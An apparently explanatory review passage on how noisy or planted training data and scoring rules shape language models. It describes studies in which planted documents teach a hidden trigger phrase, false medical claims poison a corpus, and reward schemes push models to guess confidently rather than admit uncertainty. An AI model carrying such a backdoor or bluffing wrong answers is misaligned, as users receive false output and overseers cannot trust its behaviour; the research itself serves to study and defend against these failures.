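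The order reversed once the researchers tried to correct the models. One method, steering, shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. Weak steering brought the clean model down to 36.3 and the 10% model to 16.3, with little loss in its ability to predict ordinary text. Training on preferences also worked better on the 10% model (27.5 against 38.9), while fine-tuning on examples made only a small difference. Beyond about 10%, the benefit from steering began to shrink.

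Li and colleagues attribute this to how distinctly a model represents a concept. A model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so trying to suppress it disturbs those too. They support this explanation by showing that simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activations of the model trained with 25% 4chan text than from those of the model trained on clean data.

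The same could be true of false statements, since a model that has never seen a common myth may be worse at recognising it, but the experiment did not test this. A reader can often recognise toxicity from the style and attitude of the text alone, but can't tell a false date from a true one that way. The result is a good reason to test filters before trusting them, but it doesn't justify leaving errors in the training data.

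### Small amounts of false or planted text

Very small amounts of misinformation can matter when they concern a specific subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public corpus for training language models, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (one in 100,000) with false medical claims. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

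False text can make up a far larger share of the text on one subject than of the whole corpus. Alber and colleagues found that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common medical terms in The Pile, while names of particular medicines were among the rarest. A hundred false articles would therefore raise *λ* much more for a rarely mentioned drug than for depression. They also developed a check that compares a model's output with a database of medical relationships. The review reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful output and that 81.3% of its warnings were correct.

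In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed number of bad documents had no less effect on larger models than on smaller ones, even though larger models train on more text and the documents make up a smaller share of it. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the data, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

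At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended mainly on the number of planted documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger's effect.

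One explanation, based on the formula for *λ*, is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so almost everything the model learns about it comes from the planted documents, however large the corpus is. Another, given in the paper, is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could offset the dilution. Neither explanation implies that 250 documents could change a model's answer about a famous event, because they would be far outnumbered by correct ones. The danger is greater for obscure subjects, where an honest mistake repeated on a few websites may make up most of the training text on the subject.

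### Outdated text

Text can also become wrong over time. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected medical questions from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the research on a treatment and are sometimes updated. One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. The 2011 review found too little evidence to say, while the 2019 review concluded that the antibiotics may help, though perhaps only slightly. Of the 1,535 questions with more than one review, 512 had changed their answer.

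The researchers tested eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025 on these 512 questions, at temperature zero and without a search engine. Each model had to say whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated answer to between 32% and 41% of the questions.

These percentages by themselves are weak evidence that models memorise outdated medical knowledge. Random guessing among the three options would give the outdated answer 33% of the time, and always replying "not enough information", the most common old verdict, would match it 46% of the time. Two of the models, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, scored better against the newest answers than against the old ones.

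Other findings in the paper support the idea more directly. The models often cited particular studies in their explanations, and many of the Cochrane reviews they mentioned were about ten years old. On the full set of 16,501 questions, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. All the models were trained on data reaching into 2023, so their cutoff dates cannot explain the whole decline.

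Vladika and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training corpus, which is public, for the titles of the reviews. Older reviews appeared more often, as expected, since they have had longer to spread. As in the bridge example, this favors the old answer. Yet OLMo 2 was one of the two models that did better on the newest answers, so the number of mentions cannot be the only influence. A date in the text can help a model separate old advice from new if the prompt also makes clear that the user wants the current answer.

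### Model-written text and model collapse

Text written by an earlier model can bring that model's mistakes into a new corpus. Ru and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024) and Seddik and colleagues (2024) for the finding that repeated training on synthetic text can also cause model collapse, in which a series of models gradually loses rare content because each one learns from the output of the last.

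In the bridge example, suppose the first model gives 1887 a probability of 70% and writes 100 sentences about the bridge, and a second model trains on those sentences alone. By chance, 74 of them might say 1887, so the second model would start at 74%. The next sample might move the share up or down again, and nothing pulls it back towards 70%. After about 120 generations on average, one date disappears and cannot return. The remaining date has a 70% chance of being 1887 and a 30% chance of being 1889. Rarer content can disappear sooner, since a detail found in one sentence out of 100 has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation.

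This kind of collapse happens only when each model learns mainly from its predecessor's output, with too little original text to restore what was lost. If half of the 100 sentences in every generation came from the original corpus, in the original proportions, the share for 1887 would always stay between 35% and 85%. Larger samples would also slow the drift. Greedy decoding would speed it up, because the first model would write 1887 in all 100 sentences. A largely human corpus with some model-written text does not meet these conditions, though the model-written text can still add errors.

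### Steady errors and changing answers

Most of these experiments measured average performance, not agreement between repeated runs, so any judgement about consistency has to be based largely on how training works.

When the training data contains a false statement and little that contradicts it, the model should give the same wrong answer consistently. The same applies to outdated advice that still far outnumbers its correction, and to a mistake that many websites have copied. Repeating the question won't expose such an error. Model collapse has a similar result. In the bridge example, the last model in the series gives one date every time, and there is a 30% chance that this date appeared in only a minority of the original sentences.

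Contradictory statements are the kind of noise most likely to make a model's answers vary. They vary most when the competing versions are about equally common, and near an exact tie, rounding can change even the output of greedy decoding. A model can also split its probability between answers because it has rarely seen the fact, so a split doesn't prove that the corpus contained a contradiction.

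Poisoning with a trigger causes a failure of robustness. The model may behave the same way every time on a given prompt, then change abruptly when the trigger appears. Junk text could reduce consistency by making success less certain. If a model's success rate on a task fell from 95% to 70%, its score on the consistency formula used by Rabanser and colleagues would drop from 0.81 to 0.16. The scores reported for the models trained on junk posts are averages over many questions, so they don't show whether this happened. Random characters seem to cause little of either problem.

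### From small models to frontier models

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. Vladika and colleagues note that developers don't fully disclose the pretraining data of most popular models. Xing and colleagues calculate that social and other user-generated text makes up about 17% of The Pile, but they stress that this is not an estimate for proprietary corpora. Developers also filter their data, so we can't infer how much noise reaches the model from the amount in a raw web crawl.

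The argument about conflicting statements carries over best to frontier models, because it depends on next-token training, not model size. A larger model may be better at using context to tell reliable text from unreliable text, and post-training can change the probabilities again, but next-token training still pushes the model to reproduce disagreements. The poisoning result may also generalize, since the number of documents required stayed about the same over a twentyfold range of model sizes. However, applying it to a frontier model still means extrapolating from 13 billion parameters.

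It is less certain that the results on junk and toxic text apply to frontier models. Xing and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose ARC-Challenge score fell from 57.8% to 52.7% when it answered without written reasoning, but they compared it only with the original model and not with a control trained on better text. Among the four smaller models, Qwen3 4B declined least although it had only half as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, so something other than size must matter, perhaps its earlier training. Li and colleagues say that the best share of toxic text, about 10% in their small models, has to be found by experiment in each case. For a frontier model, that would mean training several versions that differ only in their data, which only its developers can do.

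## Would a model trained on error-free text still guess?

A language model that had read only true statements would still make false ones, because no corpus contains every fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The model could have made these errors without seeing a false date in its training text, because it had learned what a birthday looks like but not when Kalai's was. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations.

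Three papers developed the argument that such guesses arise without noise. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a first version for models that write text without a prompt. The 2025 paper added prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". A revised version appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of its four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

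### Writing statements and judging them

The proof compares two tasks: writing valid statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging test, half the statements come from error-free text and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without extra training. It counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

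writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures one kind of miscalibration: the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the model's writing with the judging test, where each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the examples. If the model misclassifies an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the error is at least twice as common in the model's writing as in the test. The model can also misclassify valid statements, by giving them probabilities below this threshold. When *δ* is small, it must still put about as much probability below the threshold as real text does. The valid statements there can hold only a little of that probability, so most of it goes to errors.

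If some people's birthdays appear nowhere in the training text, a model with no other information gives each date a probability of 1/365, ignoring 29 February. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is below that, the model judges every date invalid, including the correct ones, which gives a judging error of 50%. The formula then gives a writing error of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the 364 in 365 chance that a random date is wrong.

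Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A model that has read enough text can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" almost every time, so its judging error is low and the formula implies few unavoidable mistakes.

### Facts that occur only once

How often a model will have to guess depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. The number of facts that appear exactly once provides an estimate. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Removing one statement at random before training would have a 20% chance of leaving the model with no mention of that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. This method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

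Kalai and colleagues turn the estimate into a lower bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that are the only mention of a fact, and |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to each question. In the birthday example, *s* is 20%, the second term is 0.5% and the third is 1.5%, so with *δ* at zero the model must hallucinate on at least 18% of birthday questions. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can keep its rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the bound could not be much higher. The popular summary, that models must hallucinate at least 20% of the time if 20% of facts occur once, leaves out the correction terms. These terms matter more for smaller collections. With a million birthdays instead of 100 million, the guaranteed minimum is under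 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no minimum above zero.

In this example, the model has to guess only the birthdays of people it has never read about. It could in principle memorise every birthday it had seen once.

The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so knowing one person's birthday says nothing about another's.
- Users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.
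- Each fact can be written in only one way.
- The model is calibrated in the sense of a small *δ*.

Birthdays fit the first assumption well, but the second is unrealistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They expect even more errors where it fails. That seems too one-sided, because if users ask mostly about celebrities, the model will know most of the answers and the error rate could be lower. The Nature version cites experiments by Miao and Kearns as largely confirming the relationship between hallucinations, facts that occur once and calibration.

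### False answers that the bound does not explain

Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent facts that appear repeatedly in its training text. Publications are an example, since most papers appear on the author's website, in indexes and in other papers' references. Yet invented references were among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause, and say a different architecture or training method might help. Invented references, which Queen and Zou list among their expired findings, later became less common, and this fits the suggestion.

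A model can also be badly suited to a task. Trigram models, an older kind of language model, predicted each word from the previous two. A trigram model therefore makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two openings are equally common, it must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however clean its training text is. Kalai and colleagues place letter-counting errors in the same category. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, when it has one, probably in part because the model processes text as tokens instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

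Some models give false answers even when they can state the relevant facts correctly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,925 questions that each give a description fitting two similar scientists, then a fact that rules one out. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 without web search, each with less and with more reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37.2% for DeepSeek. For 36% to 80% of the wrong choices, depending on the model and setting, the model correctly answered both questions about the decisive facts when asked them separately. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight set-ups made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

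Missing knowledge still made errors more likely. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose wrongly 6% of the time when it had answered both separate questions correctly and 37% of the time otherwise. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to strong associations from pretraining, such as the one between Einstein and special relativity, which can outweigh a "did not" in the prompt. The cause can't simply be a general preference for famous names, because in their data every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

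These errors don't contradict the bound, which sets a minimum and allows for other causes. But they limit how much the bound explains, because a two-option question whose relevant facts are all in the model's memory is very different from a question about a birthday it doesn't know.

### A model can escape by abstaining

In the example, a model could avoid making false statements by saying "I don't know" about every birthday it hasn't seen, even though the titles of these papers can give the impression that hallucination is unavoidable. The formula allows for this through *δ*. All of this model's output would lie above the threshold, compared with 80% of real text, so *δ* would be 20% and the lower bound would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues accept the point and conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a program that uses a database of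 answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

Pretraining discourages this solution because the text a model has to predict usually contains an answer. If a sentence continues with an unfamiliar person's birthday, a model that gives every date an equal chance receives a penalty of 5.9 (the natural logarithm of 365). A model that assigns 99% probability to "I don't know" and divides the remaining 1% among the dates receives a penalty of 10.5. Guessing therefore earns the lower penalty, even though "I don't know" would be a better answer if someone asked for the birthday.

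Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable for every model. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the true answer to question 1 as something model 1 doesn't say, and so on for every number. Every model then fails on at least one question. But the proof doesn't distinguish abstaining from answering falsely. If model 5 replies "I don't know" to question 5, it counts as a failure even though the model has said nothing false. The proof therefore shows only that no model can answer every question correctly.

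### The incentive to guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Guessing is therefore the better strategy even when the chance of being right is only 1%.

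A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table applies this to the model with a 30% chance.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from guessing | Better choice |
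|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2.) Giving *t* points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. At a threshold of 0.75, guessing would earn the model 0.3 points on average, while abstaining would always earn 0.75.

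To find out how common the problem is, the team reviewed ten benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, from four well-known leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, with suggested scores of 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors. The selection was small and dates from mid-2025. HELM, the project behind one of the leaderboards, also runs tests in which "I don't know" can be the correct answer, but they aren't part of the leaderboard the team reviewed.

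The effect on rankings is clearest in a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without an instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The figures in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) differ somewhat but show the same pattern. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of its extra guesses were right. It had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. Even without being told to guess,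 though, it would score below zero with a penalty of one point per error, because more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt "open rubrics", which state in the prompt how the test will score errors and abstentions. Many school exams already do this. Without such a statement, the prompt doesn't show whether the scoring favors making a best guess or answering only when nearly certain, and no single policy is best under both kinds of scoring.

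They tried the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple remedy for hallucination, each model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed, which can be a sign of low confidence. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced accuracy for all four models, for example from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. With open rubrics, it improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

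Abstaining makes no sense at zero penalty, so the researchers replaced the remedy with one in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The result at zero penalty is therefore less impressive than it sounds. With a penalty of one point, the original remedy improved scores even when the prompt did not mention the penalty, so most of the change in incentives comes from penalising errors. Stating the penalty also makes it possible to test whether a model can adjust to it.

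Current models adjust poorly to penalties for wrong answers. The four models in this experiment generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of three and nine points, each would have scored higher by never answering. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) report that 11 frontier models hardly reacted to penalties on school mathematics, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got over 10% wrong, even when the penalty for an error was 100 points and answering made sense only above 99% confidence. The different questions may explain part of the contrast, since it may be easier for a model to recognise that it lacks an obscure fact than to spot a mistake in a calculation.

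A rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the stated rule, either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Without the line, some models abstained on a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with the rule if their confidence stayed the same.

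Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. These were small models, and the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. Still, the experiment shows that an open-rubric test needs to vary the penalty and check which questions the model declines, because a single abstention rate could reflect little more than the wording of the instructions.

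### From benchmark scores to training rewards

Benchmarks measure a finished model, so their scores don't directly change its weights. OpenAI makes this point in its summary of the research. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and models, which indirectly favors guessing. This is plausible, but neither the review of benchmarks nor the SimpleQA comparison measures how strong the influence is.

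Reinforcement learning provides a more direct link. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that the standard reward for tasks with checkable answers is also 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the calculation for the 30% guess applies to training itself. They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer varied between training runs.

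With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong, abstaining on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it answered none of them. The training runs were nearly identical apart from the penalty, so they are much stronger evidence that scoring can cause guessing than any comparison of finished commercial models.

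The effect was smaller on competition mathematics with the larger Qwen3.5-4B. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and right answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer a third of the problems, including many it could have solved.

Penalised scoring has had some use outside these experiments. The Nature paper mentions a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for every wrong answer. This shows what one developer measures, but not what it rewards in training. A recent research benchmark, *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), states a reward of 4 points for a right answer and a penalty of between half a point and 2 points for a wrong one, then removes the correct option without telling the model. Even with the largest penalty, answering is worthwhile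 if the chance of being right is above 33%, so a model that doesn't detect the removal may have good reason to guess.

The training method TruthRL gives a model 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one. *TIAR* (2026) notes that this fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, however difficult the questions are, and proposes adjusting the reward for abstention to how often the model succeeds. A fixed threshold is a problem for a general assistant because a user preparing for a quiz may welcome a guess, while a guess about a medicine could be dangerous. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated. It abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it did not match the models trained for one penalty each.

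## What do wrong labels and rewards do after pretraining?

Penalising wrong answers only helps if the scorer can tell which answers are wrong. After pretraining, noise can enter a model at three points:

- Fine-tuning examples can contain wrong answers, or correct answers about facts the model never met in pretraining.
- Preference labels can contradict each other, because people disagree about which of two answers is better or pick the worse one by mistake.
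- Verifiers in reinforcement learning can accept wrong answers (false positives) or reject right ones (false negatives).

### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

Even a correct fine-tuning example may do harm. If a model has no information about where Benedict is, training it to answer "Hubbard County" makes it more likely to give a specific answer without any basis. Researchers suspected that such examples teach models to make up answers in general. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model from 2023.

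They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers each time. A fact counted as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, highly known if greedy decoding always gave it, and maybe known if greedy decoding gave it with only some sets of examples. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different kinds of facts and tested them on new questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best stopping point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, and after 50 passes.

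| Facts in the fine-tuning examples | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, stopped early | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model failed almost half the questions it had previously answered reliably. The damage came from memorising the unknown facts, which the model learned much more slowly than the others. When training stopped early, the model had learned few of them, and removing them from a mixture made almost no difference. The model trained on the natural mixture lost less than two points even after 50 passes, although about a third of the facts in the question set were unknown. The experiment used one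 model, now old, and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises later work on how the damage happens. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training examples. If so, using "I don't know" as the answer in those examples might teach it to abstain. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned answers also became more probable in unrelated contexts, which could explain why the model in the table lost facts it had known.

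### When people disagree about the better answer

To train on preferences, developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Suppose 100 people label the same pair and 20 of them pick the worse answer. If *m* measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better answer, the average penalty is

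0.8 ln(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>) + 0.2 ln(1 + e<sup>*m*</sup>),

which is lowest at *m* = 1.39. With no mistakes, the penalty would keep falling as *m* grew. Occasional random errors therefore weaken the preference without reversing it, much as conflicting dates for the bridge split the model's probability between them. However, if a pair has only one label and that label is wrong, training pushes the model the wrong way on that pair.

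The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reasons why labels vary, including fatigue, inconsistent instructions and standards that drift over time. Some errors are systematic, because longer answers look more helpful and labelers can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. Labelers can also disagree without either being wrong, since one user may want a detailed answer and another a short one.

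The frequency of labeling mistakes is hard to estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that error rates of 5% to 20% cover most real data, but gives no measurements to support this. Annotators' disagreement rate would overstate the error rate. If two annotators each make independent mistakes on 10% of pairs, they will disagree on 18% of them, even without differences in taste.

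Researchers have therefore deliberately flipped a known share of labels. In *CompassDPO* (2026), flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a safety dataset made every training method worse, and plain DPO was highly sensitive. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO and a related method, SimPO, deteriorated fastest. Each paper ranks its own new method best, so the rankings need independent confirmation, but both found plain DPO sensitive to flipped labels.

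The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that depended on answer length. Once the length-dependent flips reached 20%, Dr.DPO, a method designed to handle label noise, did worse than plain DPO. Dr.DPO had been the best of the existing methods under the random flips in *CompassDPO*. The pattern probably matters because random errors partly cancel out, while errors tied to length give the model a consistent but wrong rule to learn.

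### How a verifier's mistakes reach the model

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model makes several attempts at each problem. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, compares their rewards, which are usually 1 or 0:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts earn a reward, those two each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

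Verifiers sometimes reject right answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were right. This is a share of the rejected answers, not of all right answers. Such checkers can fail to recognise that 12/36 equals 1/3. Language models used as judges tend instead to accept wrong answers. They accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

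### Gains from meaningless rewards

These mistakes would hardly matter if a model could learn from any reward, as one well-known experiment seemed to suggest. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with several kinds of reward and tested it on the MATH-500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
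| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

The effect depended on the model. With OLMo 2 7B, which comes from a different developer, only correct rewards helped.

A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the current probability in either direction. A token at 10% can then rise to 12% or fall to 8%. A token at 90% can fall to 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, so its rise is unrestricted. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, but clipping limits increases only for the less likely one, so training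 favours what the model already tends to do. Accuracy rises if those tendencies suit the test.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that test problems were already in the pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this area to it, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards make Qwen models fall back on memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead uses training data that it describes as free of contamination, and finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task. These explanations are compatible, and in each of them the gain comes mostly from what the model had already learned before this training.

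### Wrong answers that were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, objected that some of the supposedly wrong labels in this experiment were correct. The labels were answers to mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given and that had been marked wrong. The researchers examined 20 of them and found that eight were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists, and used GPT-5 to judge the labels that still looked wrong. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They checked a final sample of 100 and found no errors by the judge.

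They trained the same model for three passes on this cleaned set. Compared with training on correct labels, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. An appendix gives slightly different figures, with the largest loss at 11.4 points on AIME. The MATH-500 result is more reliable than the AIME one because 9 points on MATH-500 is 45 problems, while 10 points on AIME is only about six, even with two years of AIME problems.

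Training on wrong labels did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box, and on some benchmarks it was up to 5.6 points worse. Because the labels were the model's own mistakes, the model could easily reproduce them, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. Its responses also became shorter. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training strengthens errors the model already tended to make.

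Still, the model trained on wrong labels did better than the base model on first attempts, so the two teams agree that such training can raise a score. They disagree about how far it falls short of training on correct labels, which was five points in the original experiment and nine in the new one. The hidden correct labels probably explain only part of this difference. In Zhu and Kang's tests, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. If it grew roughly in proportion, 16% correct labels would account for less than two points.

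The box reward also suggests that something else changed between the experiments. It ignores the labels, so cleaning them can't affect it, yet it finished 15 points behind correct rewards in the experiment by Shao and colleagues and at most about nine points behind in the new one. Zhu and Kang also didn't repeat the test with random rewards. Instead, they gave each problem a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as its answer, and the trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model. This noise differs from random rewards because each problem's number is fixed, so the same wrong answer is rewarded every time.

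Their evidence from real errors is stronger. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of the human-written answers (62%). One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, for ten passes on either the original or the corrected examples. On a separately corrected test, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. These models are much larger than the others in the dispute, and the errors were made by people while building the dataset.

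### Slower learning or the wrong lesson

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a mathematical account of when a faulty verifier is still useful. It depends on one number:

*J* = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, and one that ignores correctness has a *J* of 0. If *p* is the model's probability of answering a problem wrongly, then in the simplest version *p* changes during training at the rate

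d*p*/d*t* = −*η* · (*J*/*σ*) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so *J* alone determines the direction. Above zero, wrong answers become rarer; below zero, they take over.

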